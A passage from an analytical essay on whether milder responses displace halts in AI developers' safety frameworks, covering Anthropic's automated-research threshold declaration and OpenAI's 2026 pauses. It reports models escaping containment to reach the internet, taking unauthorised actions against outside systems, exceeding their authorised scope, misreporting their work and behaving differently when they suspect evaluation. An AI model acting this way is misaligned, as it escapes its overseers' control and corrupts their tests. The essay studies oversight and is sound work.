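Anthropic's assessment of AI research changed much more. The old and new thresholds both require the pace of progress to double, but Zinner explains that the new one measures the doubling against both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without that help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and further acceleration must look likely. To meet the threshold, Anthropic must "observe or expect" such a pace, so it does not have to wait until progress is that fast.

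In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that its leading indicators showed an acceleration of less than a factor of two. The private version of the same report was less definite. Brinsa (2026) compared the two versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* and found that the private central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought an overall acceleration above two was plausible.

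METR, which read both versions, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. It calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

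This is the best available evidence about honesty after the revision, and it counts against the strongest form of the honest-declaration view. Anthropic no longer had to stop if it met the threshold, yet it still gave the public a more reassuring account than its private one. The difference between the two accounts was small, and most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July. Still, some pressure to understate the figure evidently remained after the duty to halt ended. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's work because the information could help other developers move faster.

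In the 26 October prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic wrote that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. A week later, on 2 November, it added that it might meet the threshold imminently. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company also admitted it had not always recognised an acceleration while it was happening.

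METR published its findings on 5 November. Four days later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and reported that the model had not met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The next day, Anthropic told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

The two findings are formally compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the whole company. thezvi disputed the first, citing an estimate that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. In 32 of 100 repeated fits of the data, the factor was 2 or more. A result like this would have made it difficult for Anthropic to rule out the threshold under version 2.2 of its policy. thezvi also suggested that Anthropic might have weakened the released model's research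 abilities to keep it below the threshold, but his only evidence was that METR had tested a stronger early version.

Anthropic did not need to have any of the old ASL-4 protections ready when it made this declaration. Its policy at the threshold consists of plans, including better records of AI development and more security research. This is the closest the record comes to the case the honest-declaration view describes, because Anthropic made the declaration based on what it expected, about an ability that would previously have required something it did not know how to build.

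But Anthropic also had new incentives other than the less burdensome response. By November, METR had spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and was about to publish a figure close to two. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and US securities law can make a company liable to investors for misleading statements in a prospectus. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic's choice of where to make the declaration suggests that legal disclosure mattered, although the company may have intended to publish a fuller report later.

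### Why the comparison is weak

Almost everything else changed along with the duty to halt. Anthropic assessed different models before and after February 2026. It replaced a biological threshold about help to state weapons programmes with one about substituting for rare experts, and it changed the baseline against which it measured research progress. Sixteen employees supplied the main evidence about AI research for Opus 4.6, whereas by November METR had interviews, unreleased benchmark scores and a private Risk Report.

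Even METR's check has limits. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's reviewers found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

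For most other entries in the table, the developer interpreted its own tests and published the result. Outside testers sometimes disagree. OpenAI's tests for High biological abilities showed a slight decline from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, while Sequitur Research found large improvements. Models that suspect they are being evaluated can also distort the results, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Mythos 5.2 both showed more of this awareness than earlier models. A finding of "not reached" may therefore reflect how a model behaves in tests.

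The table also omits the cases that matter most to the dispute, in which staff suspected a model had reached a threshold but the company never declared it. Eight declarations from two companies are too few to estimate how often this happens. They are also not independent, because each new model usually inherits the safeguards and much of the reasoning from the previous one.

### Whether abilities simply grew

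The rival explanation is that Anthropic declared the research threshold in November because its models had only recently come close to it. Good evidence supports this. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Employees using Anthropic's strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Such self-reports are unreliable about the size of the effect, but they are consistent with the faster rise in scores.

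Anthropic's estimates also rose in steps. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* lists an acceleration of at least 1.5 from the Opus 5.5 system card and about 1.7 from a later Haiku system card, followed by METR's 1.9. A company that suddenly felt free to admit what it had long known would more likely have moved straight to its final figure. Anthropic's leaders already thought in February that the threshold might be reached within two years, so a declaration eight and a half months later was early but not surprising.

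OpenAI, by comparison, kept the same framework between July 2025 and November 2026, while its declarations moved from High in biology to High in cybersecurity, then to Critical in cybersecurity and High in self-improvement. Changes in the written consequences therefore cannot explain that sequence. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported OpenAI's self-improvement finding eight days after Anthropic told investors about its own threshold. The two thresholds differ, but the simplest explanation for the similar timing is that both companies' models had become much better at AI research. The revision may still have affected when Anthropic spoke and how plainly, but growth in abilities probably explains most of the difference between February and November.

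An outside evaluator could separate the two explanations by testing archived models from before and after the revision against both the old and the new definitions, without knowing what Anthropic had concluded about each model. If an older model met a threshold that Anthropic had said it did not reach, growth in abilities could not explain why Anthropic had not declared the threshold met. The evaluator would need to use the same tools and effort for every model, because modern tools could make an old model look more dangerous than it did at the time.

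Dated private estimates would help even more. On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish an analysis of its pace of progress, including how it stood against its policy. If staff had recorded their estimates before the revision, outsiders could see whether the gap between private belief and public statement narrowed after the duty to stop was removed. The August report shows a small gap after the change, but nobody outside Anthropic has a comparable pair of documents from before it.

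## The record of pauses and withheld models in 2026

A threshold declaration requires little of a developer if the safeguards it calls for are already running. Suspending work or shelving a finished model requires more, so the pauses and withheld models of 2026 are better evidence of how developers respond to danger. From April to November, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI announced at least 14 such measures. Only one, an 11-day stop at OpenAI, was broad enough to count as a halt. It followed a security incident, and no threshold declaration prompted it.

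### The measures by date

The table lists measures with different scopes separately, even when a company announced them together. It includes only measures the companies made public, so it probably misses some shorter pauses. RL stands for reinforcement learning.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Scope | Trigger | Length | What ended it | Framework clause cited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos Preview; chosen companies had access | The model's hacking abilities | Open-ended | The public got a more restricted model, Claude Fable 5, in June | None reported |
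| July | OpenAI | Internal deployment of a model built for long tasks | The model's persistence exposed security weaknesses | Unclear | Unclear | None reported |
| July | OpenAI | Frontier models' work in research clusters, where it involved running code or using internet-capable tools | Hugging Face breach | Varied by workload | Stricter controls on each workload | No |
| 7 August | OpenAI | Internal work on Astra that fell short of new security requirements | OpenAI could not rule out the Critical threshold in cybersecurity | At least 11 days for many workloads | Move to more secure environments | The framework, but not its halt clause |
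| August | OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for deployment | Hugging Face breach and early evidence about Astra | Two weeks | Hardened environments and wider monitoring | No specific clause |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned frontier RL run | Same | Until 28 August | OpenAI restarted the run after smaller-scale tests | No specific clause |
| August | Anthropic | External cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | Followed incidents during tests | Several weeks | Unclear | None reported |
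| 1 September | OpenAI | Full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra, limited to a small group of testers | Critical finding | Open-ended | OpenAI planned to widen access | Critical threshold |
| By mid-September | Meta | Release of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Unclear | Unclear | None reported |
| 20 September | OpenAI | **Halt:** training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days | Security repairs and a ban on internet access during training | None reported |
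| Late September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not stay reliably within its authorised scope | Permanent | GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it on 17 November | None reported |
| 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Need for better detection of misuse | Open-ended | Still in force | None reported |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Precaution, with no incident behind it | At least six weeks | Due to end in January | None reported |
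| 30 November | Anthropic | Use of a new frontier model in research on later models | Risk of runaway self-improvement | 14 days per model | Expires automatically | None reported |

### OpenAI's pauses before the Astra release

OpenAI disclosed one of its summer pauses in July. It had paused the internal deployment of a model that could keep working towards an objective for a very long time. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one might keep trying until it found a weakness. OpenAI concluded that tests before deployment were not enough alone, and that it should also begin with limited, monitored use that it could pause or reverse. Under that approach, a pause is an ordinary part of introducing a model.

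The Hugging Face breach led to a much wider stop. OpenAI immediately paused frontier-model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a limited form of code execution fairly quickly, then decided workload by workload what else could resume. OpenAI started with a broad measure and narrowed it as it learned more, which is the order xAI's framework prescribes for emergencies.

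The next pause did come from a capability threshold. On the night of 6 August, after several days of evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused any internal activity involving Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, and planned to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model.

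By 18 August, OpenAI had also suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and was still holding back its largest planned run. The pause was partial, because smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Many Astra workloads had yet to move to more secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, so the pause most affected work that made the model more capable.

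TechSpot (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said when the slowdown began or when its normal pace would resume, and asked whether a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced the decision. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a different reason in a post quoted in SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*. He wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities seemed to be outstripping safety, and that he expected "confidence in safety" to increasingly set the pace. OpenAI itself judges whether it has that confidence, and on 28 August it judged that it could start the large run.

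### Whether Astra met the halt clause

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold. The framework's halt clause applies at this level, but OpenAI released Astra two days later. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were due to get it over the following days. The public version refused advanced cybersecurity requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have the full abilities.

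Whether OpenAI broke its own rule depends on when the clause took effect. If the clause applied as soon as OpenAI could not rule out the threshold, it took effect on the night of 6 August. The clause lets development resume once the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI published a list of stronger controls the next day. If that list was sufficient, the required halt lasted less than a day. If the clause required a firm finding, it took effect on 1 September, when OpenAI had already spent more than three weeks putting controls in place. On either reading, OpenAI could comply with the clause's wording without stopping for long.

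OpenAI did not claim in either of its August posts to have begun or ended a halt. It described its measures as steps to let "further development of this model" proceed "safely and securely". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI appears to have relied on the framework's separate rule about safeguards during development and applied it to each workload separately. Work continued if it met the new standard and otherwise waited.

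OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that fell short. Under a stricter reading of the framework, it would have stopped all work on Astra on 7 August and resumed only after someone confirmed that the safeguards were adequate. The partial pause is the best candidate in the record for an intermediate response that displaced a halt.

But the same episode also supports the honest-declaration view. OpenAI made its announcement within a day, on preliminary evidence, at a threshold that on paper required its most severe response. If executives had expected to lose months of work on Astra, they would have had a strong reason to order more tests first. They may have announced quickly because they already read the clause as allowing most work to continue. That lenient reading would then have both encouraged the declaration and made a halt unnecessary, as the numerical model of a developer's choice predicts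 when a middle option puts little burden on the developer.

InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that both models OpenAI released on 17 November reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and that Astra also reached High in self-improvement. OpenAI sells the cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, for everyday work at $2 per million input tokens. Eleven weeks after the first Critical finding, OpenAI was therefore offering a Critical model as a general assistant. That could be reasonable if the model's safeguards reliably block dangerous requests, but it also means that a Critical finding in cybersecurity no longer implies any noticeable interruption at OpenAI.

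### The 11-day halt

In September, a research model gained limited internet access from a training environment that OpenAI had meant to keep closed. OpenAI contained the incident and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models.

Some wire reports, including NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, put the incident on 2 September. The correct date is almost certainly 20 September, and the wire copy may have dropped the zero. IT之家 gives the 20th in its account of OpenAI's 18 November post. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, which gives the same date. On Saturday, 26 September, the journalist Jeremy Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) placed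 the escape "just last weekend".

The scope of OpenAI's stop is less certain. Press Trust of India quoted OpenAI as saying that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. If "with tool-use" applies to the whole list, pretraining could have continued, because a model in that stage learns from stored data and does not use tools. OpenAI's announcement that it had resumed mentioned only reinforcement learning and internal use, which fits that reading. The stop counts as a halt if "all other training" has its ordinary meaning, but on the narrower reading it was a very large partial pause and there were no halts in 2026.

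During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the company said the agents had found vulnerabilities in "almost every one" of the services it had kept connected after July. OpenAI fixed the flaws and decided to train its frontier models without internet access until it had adequate safeguards. It announced the resumption in *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October, more than three weeks after training restarted.

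OpenAI did not need outside approval to restart training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

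The halt began 23 days after OpenAI started its largest training run and 17 days after it began to release Astra. Kahn reported that the security improvements OpenAI had made since July had proved insufficient. The August pauses therefore ended before containment was good enough. Proponents of the off-ramp view warn about this kind of failure, because the company that wanted to resume also decided when it was ready. However, OpenAI may have believed in good faith that its August repairs were adequate. When they failed, it stopped far more of its work than before, although milder measures were still available.

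### GPT-6.1 Astra and the rapid-stop control

During the halt, OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). These reasons concern the model's behaviour and involve no new capability threshold, so the framework's threshold rules do not explain the decision.

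Withholding the model did not replace the halt, because the two measures covered different activities and overlapped in time. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day halt but never released GPT-6.1 Astra. It released GPT-6.2 Astra to customers on 17 November, and that model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5% on a test of professional work at a twentieth of the cost, according to InfoCity. OpenAI was still among the leading developers after the halt and the cancelled release.

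On 9 November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Every job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. Before producing more output, the shared software that runs the models checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. If a monitoring system detects a problem and triggers a stop, Control Room withdraws permission, and output ends within 35 seconds. OpenAI put the control in the shared software because researchers constantly change the code of individual jobs.

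If Control Room itself breaks down, every request fails, so the default in an emergency is to stop.

OpenAI can quickly suspend one suspicious job without disturbing the others, so intermediate responses set its work back much less. This does less to reduce the setback from a halt, which comes mostly from lost time and rivals' progress. If OpenAI behaves like the developer in the numerical model, Control Room will lead it to intervene more often and halt less often. That could still make its research safer if the small stops catch most problems.

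### Anthropic's restrictions and delays

Anthropic had delayed a model before 2026. In February 2025, shortly before Claude 3.7 Sonnet was due to launch, safety staff warned Amodei that it might help people make biological weapons. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, he ordered more tests while closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. After nearly a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the decision painful. A rule that offered only a halt would have made it harder to ask for those extra days.

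On 7 April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected technology and cybersecurity companies because of the model's hacking abilities. It was the first AI company to do this with a new model, according to Axios' *OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use* (2026). The practice spread within days, as OpenAI was already preparing a security product for a small set of partners. Two months later, Anthropic released the more restricted Claude Fable 5 to the public. Limiting access kept the most dangerous abilities from most users while development continued and selected customers used the model.

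Anthropic's next measures, disclosed in a 31 August post titled *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, were to halt external cybersecurity evaluations and pause higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Like OpenAI, it had found its models taking unauthorised actions against outside systems during tests. The pause was partial because training in other environments could continue.

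The 30 November measures were broader. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January and suspended the general release of new frontier models. Any newly trained model that advances the frontier must wait 14 days before it can help with research on later models, so that staff can study it before it influences its successors. Safety research is exempt. Scripps News reports that Anthropic was using the six-week pause to move technical employees to safety and security projects and to set up computing systems that better protect model weights.

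The measures came 20 days after Anthropic declared on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which suggests a connection. The 14-day wait directly addresses the danger behind that threshold. Anthropic's policy did not require the wait, so if the measures were a response to the declaration, the company went beyond its own framework after acknowledging the danger. However, the public accounts do not report Amodei giving the declaration as his reason, and the press had reported employees' fears about unreleased models less than a week before the measures.

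### Amodei's argument against a pause

In the essay announcing the delay, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed the last of these.

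Amodei's position had changed little since September. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models* reported that his earlier essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", explicitly distinguished slowing progress from halting training. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

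Amodei offers a delay as an alternative to a halt, but by his account Anthropic was not about to halt, so the delay did not replace one. The realistic alternative was to start pretraining in November. His promise to stop if safe development proved impossible could still lead to a halt, but the published accounts of the essay do not include a test result or an incident that would change his mind. Without one, staff and investors cannot tell how close Anthropic is to halting.

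Amodei does want binding limits for the whole industry. He called for laws that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved correspondingly. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a highly critical article, says he also wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next one, and to let a qualified agency extend that wait. Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter as long as the shortest he proposes. The difference is consistent with his view that competition limits what one company can do alone.

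Amodei described six weeks as substantial because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its share price rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. One day's movement in a newly listed stock is weak evidence, since many other things affect the price, but it does suggest that announcing a modest delay need not cause a financial crisis. This matters for both views, because each assumes that strong responses are expensive for the company.

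### What rivals and outsiders can check

Outsiders can see that Anthropic has not released a model, but they cannot easily confirm that it delayed one, because the six weeks are counted from a starting date on a private schedule. If the computing systems for the new model were not going to be ready until January, Anthropic could have announced the same delay without losing any time. Evaluators with access to the schedule and the training systems could determine whether this happened. Amodei has asked for evaluators with nearly the same access as employees, though the reports of his November essay do not describe anyone checking this particular delay.

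Rivals also have trouble checking one another's standards. Hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own account of pacing. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they said the September stop hurt OpenAI competitively and that the company had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. They proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed each limit, but Altman and Brockman did not say who would enforce this.

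OpenAI suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. It published figures for its own models but calculated them on internal code, so nobody else can verify them. Pachocki acknowledged that laboratories would find the figures hard to compare, and that perplexity does not capture improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer close to a limit could therefore dispute the measurement, as it can now dispute a capability evaluation.

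Outside access is improving. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The four will be able to examine some internal models, source code and monitoring systems, and METR will study alignment and monitoring with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. None of them has the power to stop that run. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, raised the opposite worry about Amodei's proposals. Freedom Bunker quotes him objecting that they would give officials unchecked control over the industry and favour large companies that could afford the lawyers.

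Google's rivals could not count on it to pause when they did, which shows why a company might hesitate to slow down alone. Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, and claimed first place for the last of them on an index of coding agents. One of its product leaders, Logan Kilpatrick, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. Google may have tested the models thoroughly, and the releases do not prove that it ignored a danger.

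Meta was less enthusiastic about an industry-wide slowdown than Anthropic or OpenAI. According to ETV Bharat, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that one was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He was using an intermediate response at his own company to argue against a broader stop. This political form of the off-ramp effect could matter even if the Muse delay did not replace a halt at Meta.

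### Whether milder measures came first

OpenAI's measures alternately tightened and loosened rather than growing steadily more severe. A broad stop in July was followed by narrower pauses in August and then a release. After the September incident, OpenAI halted training, then resumed it with a restriction on internet access that appears permanent. Each tightening followed an incident or a test result, and each relaxation followed repairs that OpenAI judged sufficient. Anthropic's measures became broader between April and November, but they addressed different risks, and no incident prompted the last set.

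OpenAI halted because of another containment failure. Milder measures came first, but they do not seem to have caused the halt by preparing the company to go further. The August pauses may have made halting easier, because by then OpenAI had practised suspending workloads and decided which to restore first. They may also have delayed the halt. If the company had kept its research models fully offline from July, as it did from October, the September incident might not have happened and it would have had no reason to halt.

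OpenAI's written halt clause could not have applied to the worst event of the year, the Hugging Face breach. The framework requires a halt only for models rated Critical. Astra was the first model to receive that rating, and it was not involved in the breach, so the models that were involved fell below the threshold. Capability thresholds describe what a model could do, whereas the July and September incidents concerned what models did in environments that failed to contain them. A developer could follow every threshold rule and still have no instruction about when such an incident should stop its work.

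This weakens both views as accounts of 2026. Only the Astra decision in August comes close to being a case where a developer chose a milder option instead of halting. The incidents also provide little evidence about honest declarations, because companies had other reasons to disclose events that affected outside organisations. Hugging Face, for example, could discover the breach itself.

### Counting halts and intermediate responses

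The table lists one halt and 13 intermediate responses: eight partial pauses, three withheld or delayed releases, and two limits on access. OpenAI announced two of the August measures together, and Anthropic announced three together on 30 November. If each joint announcement counts once, there are 10 intermediate responses instead of 13. On the narrow reading of OpenAI's September statement, there were no halts.

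The ratio also gives every measure equal weight. Anthropic's six-week delay will last almost four times as long as OpenAI's halt, and might give safety researchers more useful time even though it stops less. A 14-day wait with an exemption for safety work is a much smaller interruption than either.

A more serious problem is that nobody knows how many halts the evidence justified. OpenAI stopped once, in September. If that was the only time it had good reason to stop, it stopped every time it should have, but if it also had good reason in July and August, it stopped only one time in three. The table would look the same in either case. Readers can't tell which is true from the companies' announcements, which describe the chosen measure and rarely mention a stronger one that executives rejected.

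Internal records would be especially useful for 7 August, when OpenAI chose which Astra work to suspend, and for 28 August, when it started its largest run before its containment was adequate. The lawsuit California filed against OpenAI in November could make those records public. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 involving a loss of control, and that OpenAI put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

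## What choice experiments show about middle options

Experiments can show how similar people handle the same problem with and without a middle option, which the record of real pauses cannot. Some results support the off-ramp view and others support the honest-declaration view, but the two sets are compatible.

### How the middle attracts choices

People often favour an option because it lies between two others, a tendency called the compromise effect. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, tested it on 372 students, who chose among products that differed in two respects. Students chose a calculator with 16 functions and a 3% chance of needing repair 26% of the time when it was the simplest and most reliable on offer. They chose it 48% of the time when the list also had a simpler, more reliable model, which made the first one the middle option. Across 11 comparisons, a product's share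 was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was the middle option, and nine of the differences were statistically significant.

An extreme option can make the middle option more popular even when people cannot choose the extreme one. When students chose between two calculator batteries, 43% took the one that lasted longer but was more likely to corrode. That share rose to 60% when the list also included a battery they could not buy, which lasted even longer and was even more likely to corrode.

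In *Choice in Context*, Simonson and Tversky found the same pattern with real products from a shopping catalogue. Participants split evenly between a $170 camera and a $240 one. When the options also included a $470 camera, 22% chose the cheapest, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive.

If a response ladder ends with a partial pause, adding a halt above it might lead some people who would have settled for extra monitoring to choose the partial pause, because it no longer looks extreme. This compromise effect is a reason to keep a halt on the ladder even if hardly anyone would choose it, since removing the halt may make a partial pause look drastic.

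The off-ramp view concerns a different change, the addition of a middle option between two existing extremes. Simonson and Tversky tested this too. When participants chose between a $40 cassette player and a $150 one, 51% chose the cheaper player and 49% the more expensive one. When a $65 player was added, 48% chose it. The $40 player's share fell to 9%, while the $150 player's share fell only to 43%. In a similar test with binoculars, adding one of the middle options raised the share of the most powerful pair from 55% to 71%.

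Simonson and Tversky speculated that shoppers see quality as the purpose of a purchase and price only as the means, so they avoid the lowest quality more strongly than the highest price. If executives see safety as the purpose and delay as the means, a middle option should mostly replace carrying on unchanged. If they see the new model as the purpose, the middle option should mostly replace halting. Nobody appears to have tested this with safety decisions.

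### Why people choose the middle

Simonson and Tversky attributed the effect to extremeness aversion. People give more weight to an option's disadvantages than to its advantages. An extreme option has one large disadvantage compared with the opposite extreme, while a middle option has only small disadvantages compared with either, so the middle option looks better.

Fear of loss may not fully explain the compromise effect. Trueblood (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, found the effect in a task where participants only had to judge what they saw. Fear of loss is a less natural explanation when nobody is buying or giving up anything.

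Simonson proposed that people choose the middle option when they are unsure what they want and need a reason they can defend. He asked 100 other students to predict how a class would react to particular choices. The students expected less criticism of a middle choice, though they did not think it would be easier to justify. When he asked whom they would be more likely to criticise, 65 named someone who tended to avoid middle options and 35 named someone who tended to pick them. Middle choices seemed safe, but some students called people who made them "wishy washy".

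Executives also answer to boards, employees and regulators, so it matters whether expecting to be evaluated strengthens the effect. In a pilot with 147 students, the effect was significantly stronger among those who expected their choices to be evaluated in class. In the main experiment, the difference averaged only 2.6 points and was not significant. Simonson suggested that the warning about evaluation was less convincing at two of the three universities.

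There is also reason for caution about this kind of research, because other researchers could not reproduce a related result, the attraction effect. In this effect, an option becomes more popular when a clearly inferior version of it is added. The demonstrations they could not reproduce included Trueblood's and two of Simonson and Tversky's. The compromise effect is a separate finding, but it comes from some of the same experiments.

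### When a mild measure lowers support for a strong one

Each participant in these experiments could choose only one product. A developer can add safeguards and also halt, so experiments that let people choose both measures are closer to its situation.

In one experiment, 201 online participants imagined they were policymakers. Some could only accept or reject a carbon tax of $40 a ton, and 70% accepted it. Others could also adopt a "nudge", a rule enrolling households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. Only 55% of this group supported the tax, either alone or together with the nudge. In a larger repeat, support was 72% without the nudge option and 63% with it, a difference just short of statistical significance.

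The researchers then checked whether people simply disliked adopting two policies at once. They described the tax's costs more fully to 802 new participants. Support for the tax fell from 45% to 26% when the green electricity nudge was available, but was 44% when the nudge concerned retirement savings. A mild measure therefore reduced support for the tax only when it addressed the same problem.

The order of the questions also affected support for the tax, but not for the nudge. In a further experiment, 61% supported the tax if they decided on it first, compared with 43% if they had already decided on the nudge. Support for the nudge was about 86% in either order. A board worried about this effect could discuss a halt first and lesser measures afterwards.

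The researchers concluded that the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem without much sacrifice. On average, participants rated the nudge about as effective as the tax, or more effective, although the tax would reduce emissions far more. This misjudgement was only part of the explanation, because even people who knew the tax was more effective became less willing to adopt it. They seem to have welcomed a reason to avoid its cost.

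Giving people more information removed the effect. In the last experiment, support for the tax was 70% when people considered it first and 60% when they considered the nudge first. Support recovered to 72% among people who read that the nudge would do little before they decided on the tax, and to 73% among those who learned that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes. The warning hardly affected support for the nudge, which was 79% with the warning and 82% without it.

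For a frontier developer, the equivalents would be an outside test of its safeguards and a plan that makes a halt less expensive. Either might keep the developer willing to halt without removing the milder measures.

Small actions can have a similar effect after people have taken them. Seth Werfel reported in 2017 that reminding people of their own efforts to save energy reduced their support for government action on climate change. He linked the drop to a sense that people had already made enough progress. An executive who has just approved several partial pauses could feel the same way about a halt, especially if colleagues have praised each pause as evidence of caution.

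### Jurors who can only acquit or convict of murder

During the Detroit riots of 1967, a white police officer shot and killed Auburey Pollard, a young black man, at the Algiers Motel. At the officer's trial, the judge told the jurors to choose between acquittal and first-degree murder, and did not let them consider second-degree murder or manslaughter. They acquitted him. Many lawyers thought that the missing options had caused the acquittal, though both the defence and the prosecution had objected to the instruction.

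The psychologist Neil Vidmar simulated the choice with mock jurors in an experiment published in 1972. According to Kaplan and Simon (1972), in *Latitude and Severity of Sentencing Options, Race of the Victim*, 54% of Vidmar's participants acquitted when the only alternative was first-degree murder, compared with 8% when they could also choose the lesser verdicts. Convictions for first-degree murder also fell, from 46% to 8%.

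Vidmar used a single case with ambiguous evidence. Kaplan and Simon gave 307 students an account of a driver who had killed someone, and varied the strength of the evidence. In the strongest version the driver was drunk and ran a red light, and in the weakest he was sober and the victim darted into the road. Each of three groups could acquit or convict of one particular crime, and a fourth could choose among acquittal, manslaughter, second-degree murder and first-degree murder. The students saw the sentence for each crime but no legal definition.

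Students acquitted more often when the only available penalty was harsher. Overall, 49% acquitted when the only alternative was a manslaughter conviction, 61% when it was second-degree murder and 76% when it was first-degree murder. With the strongest evidence, the figures were 0%, 21% and 43%. (These percentages combine the results for black and white victims, recalculated from the individual groups because a few of the printed totals are inconsistent.) Students given the same facts therefore wanted more proof before imposing a longer sentence. This is the best experimental support for the honest-declaration view's claim that a severe response raises the effective trigger.

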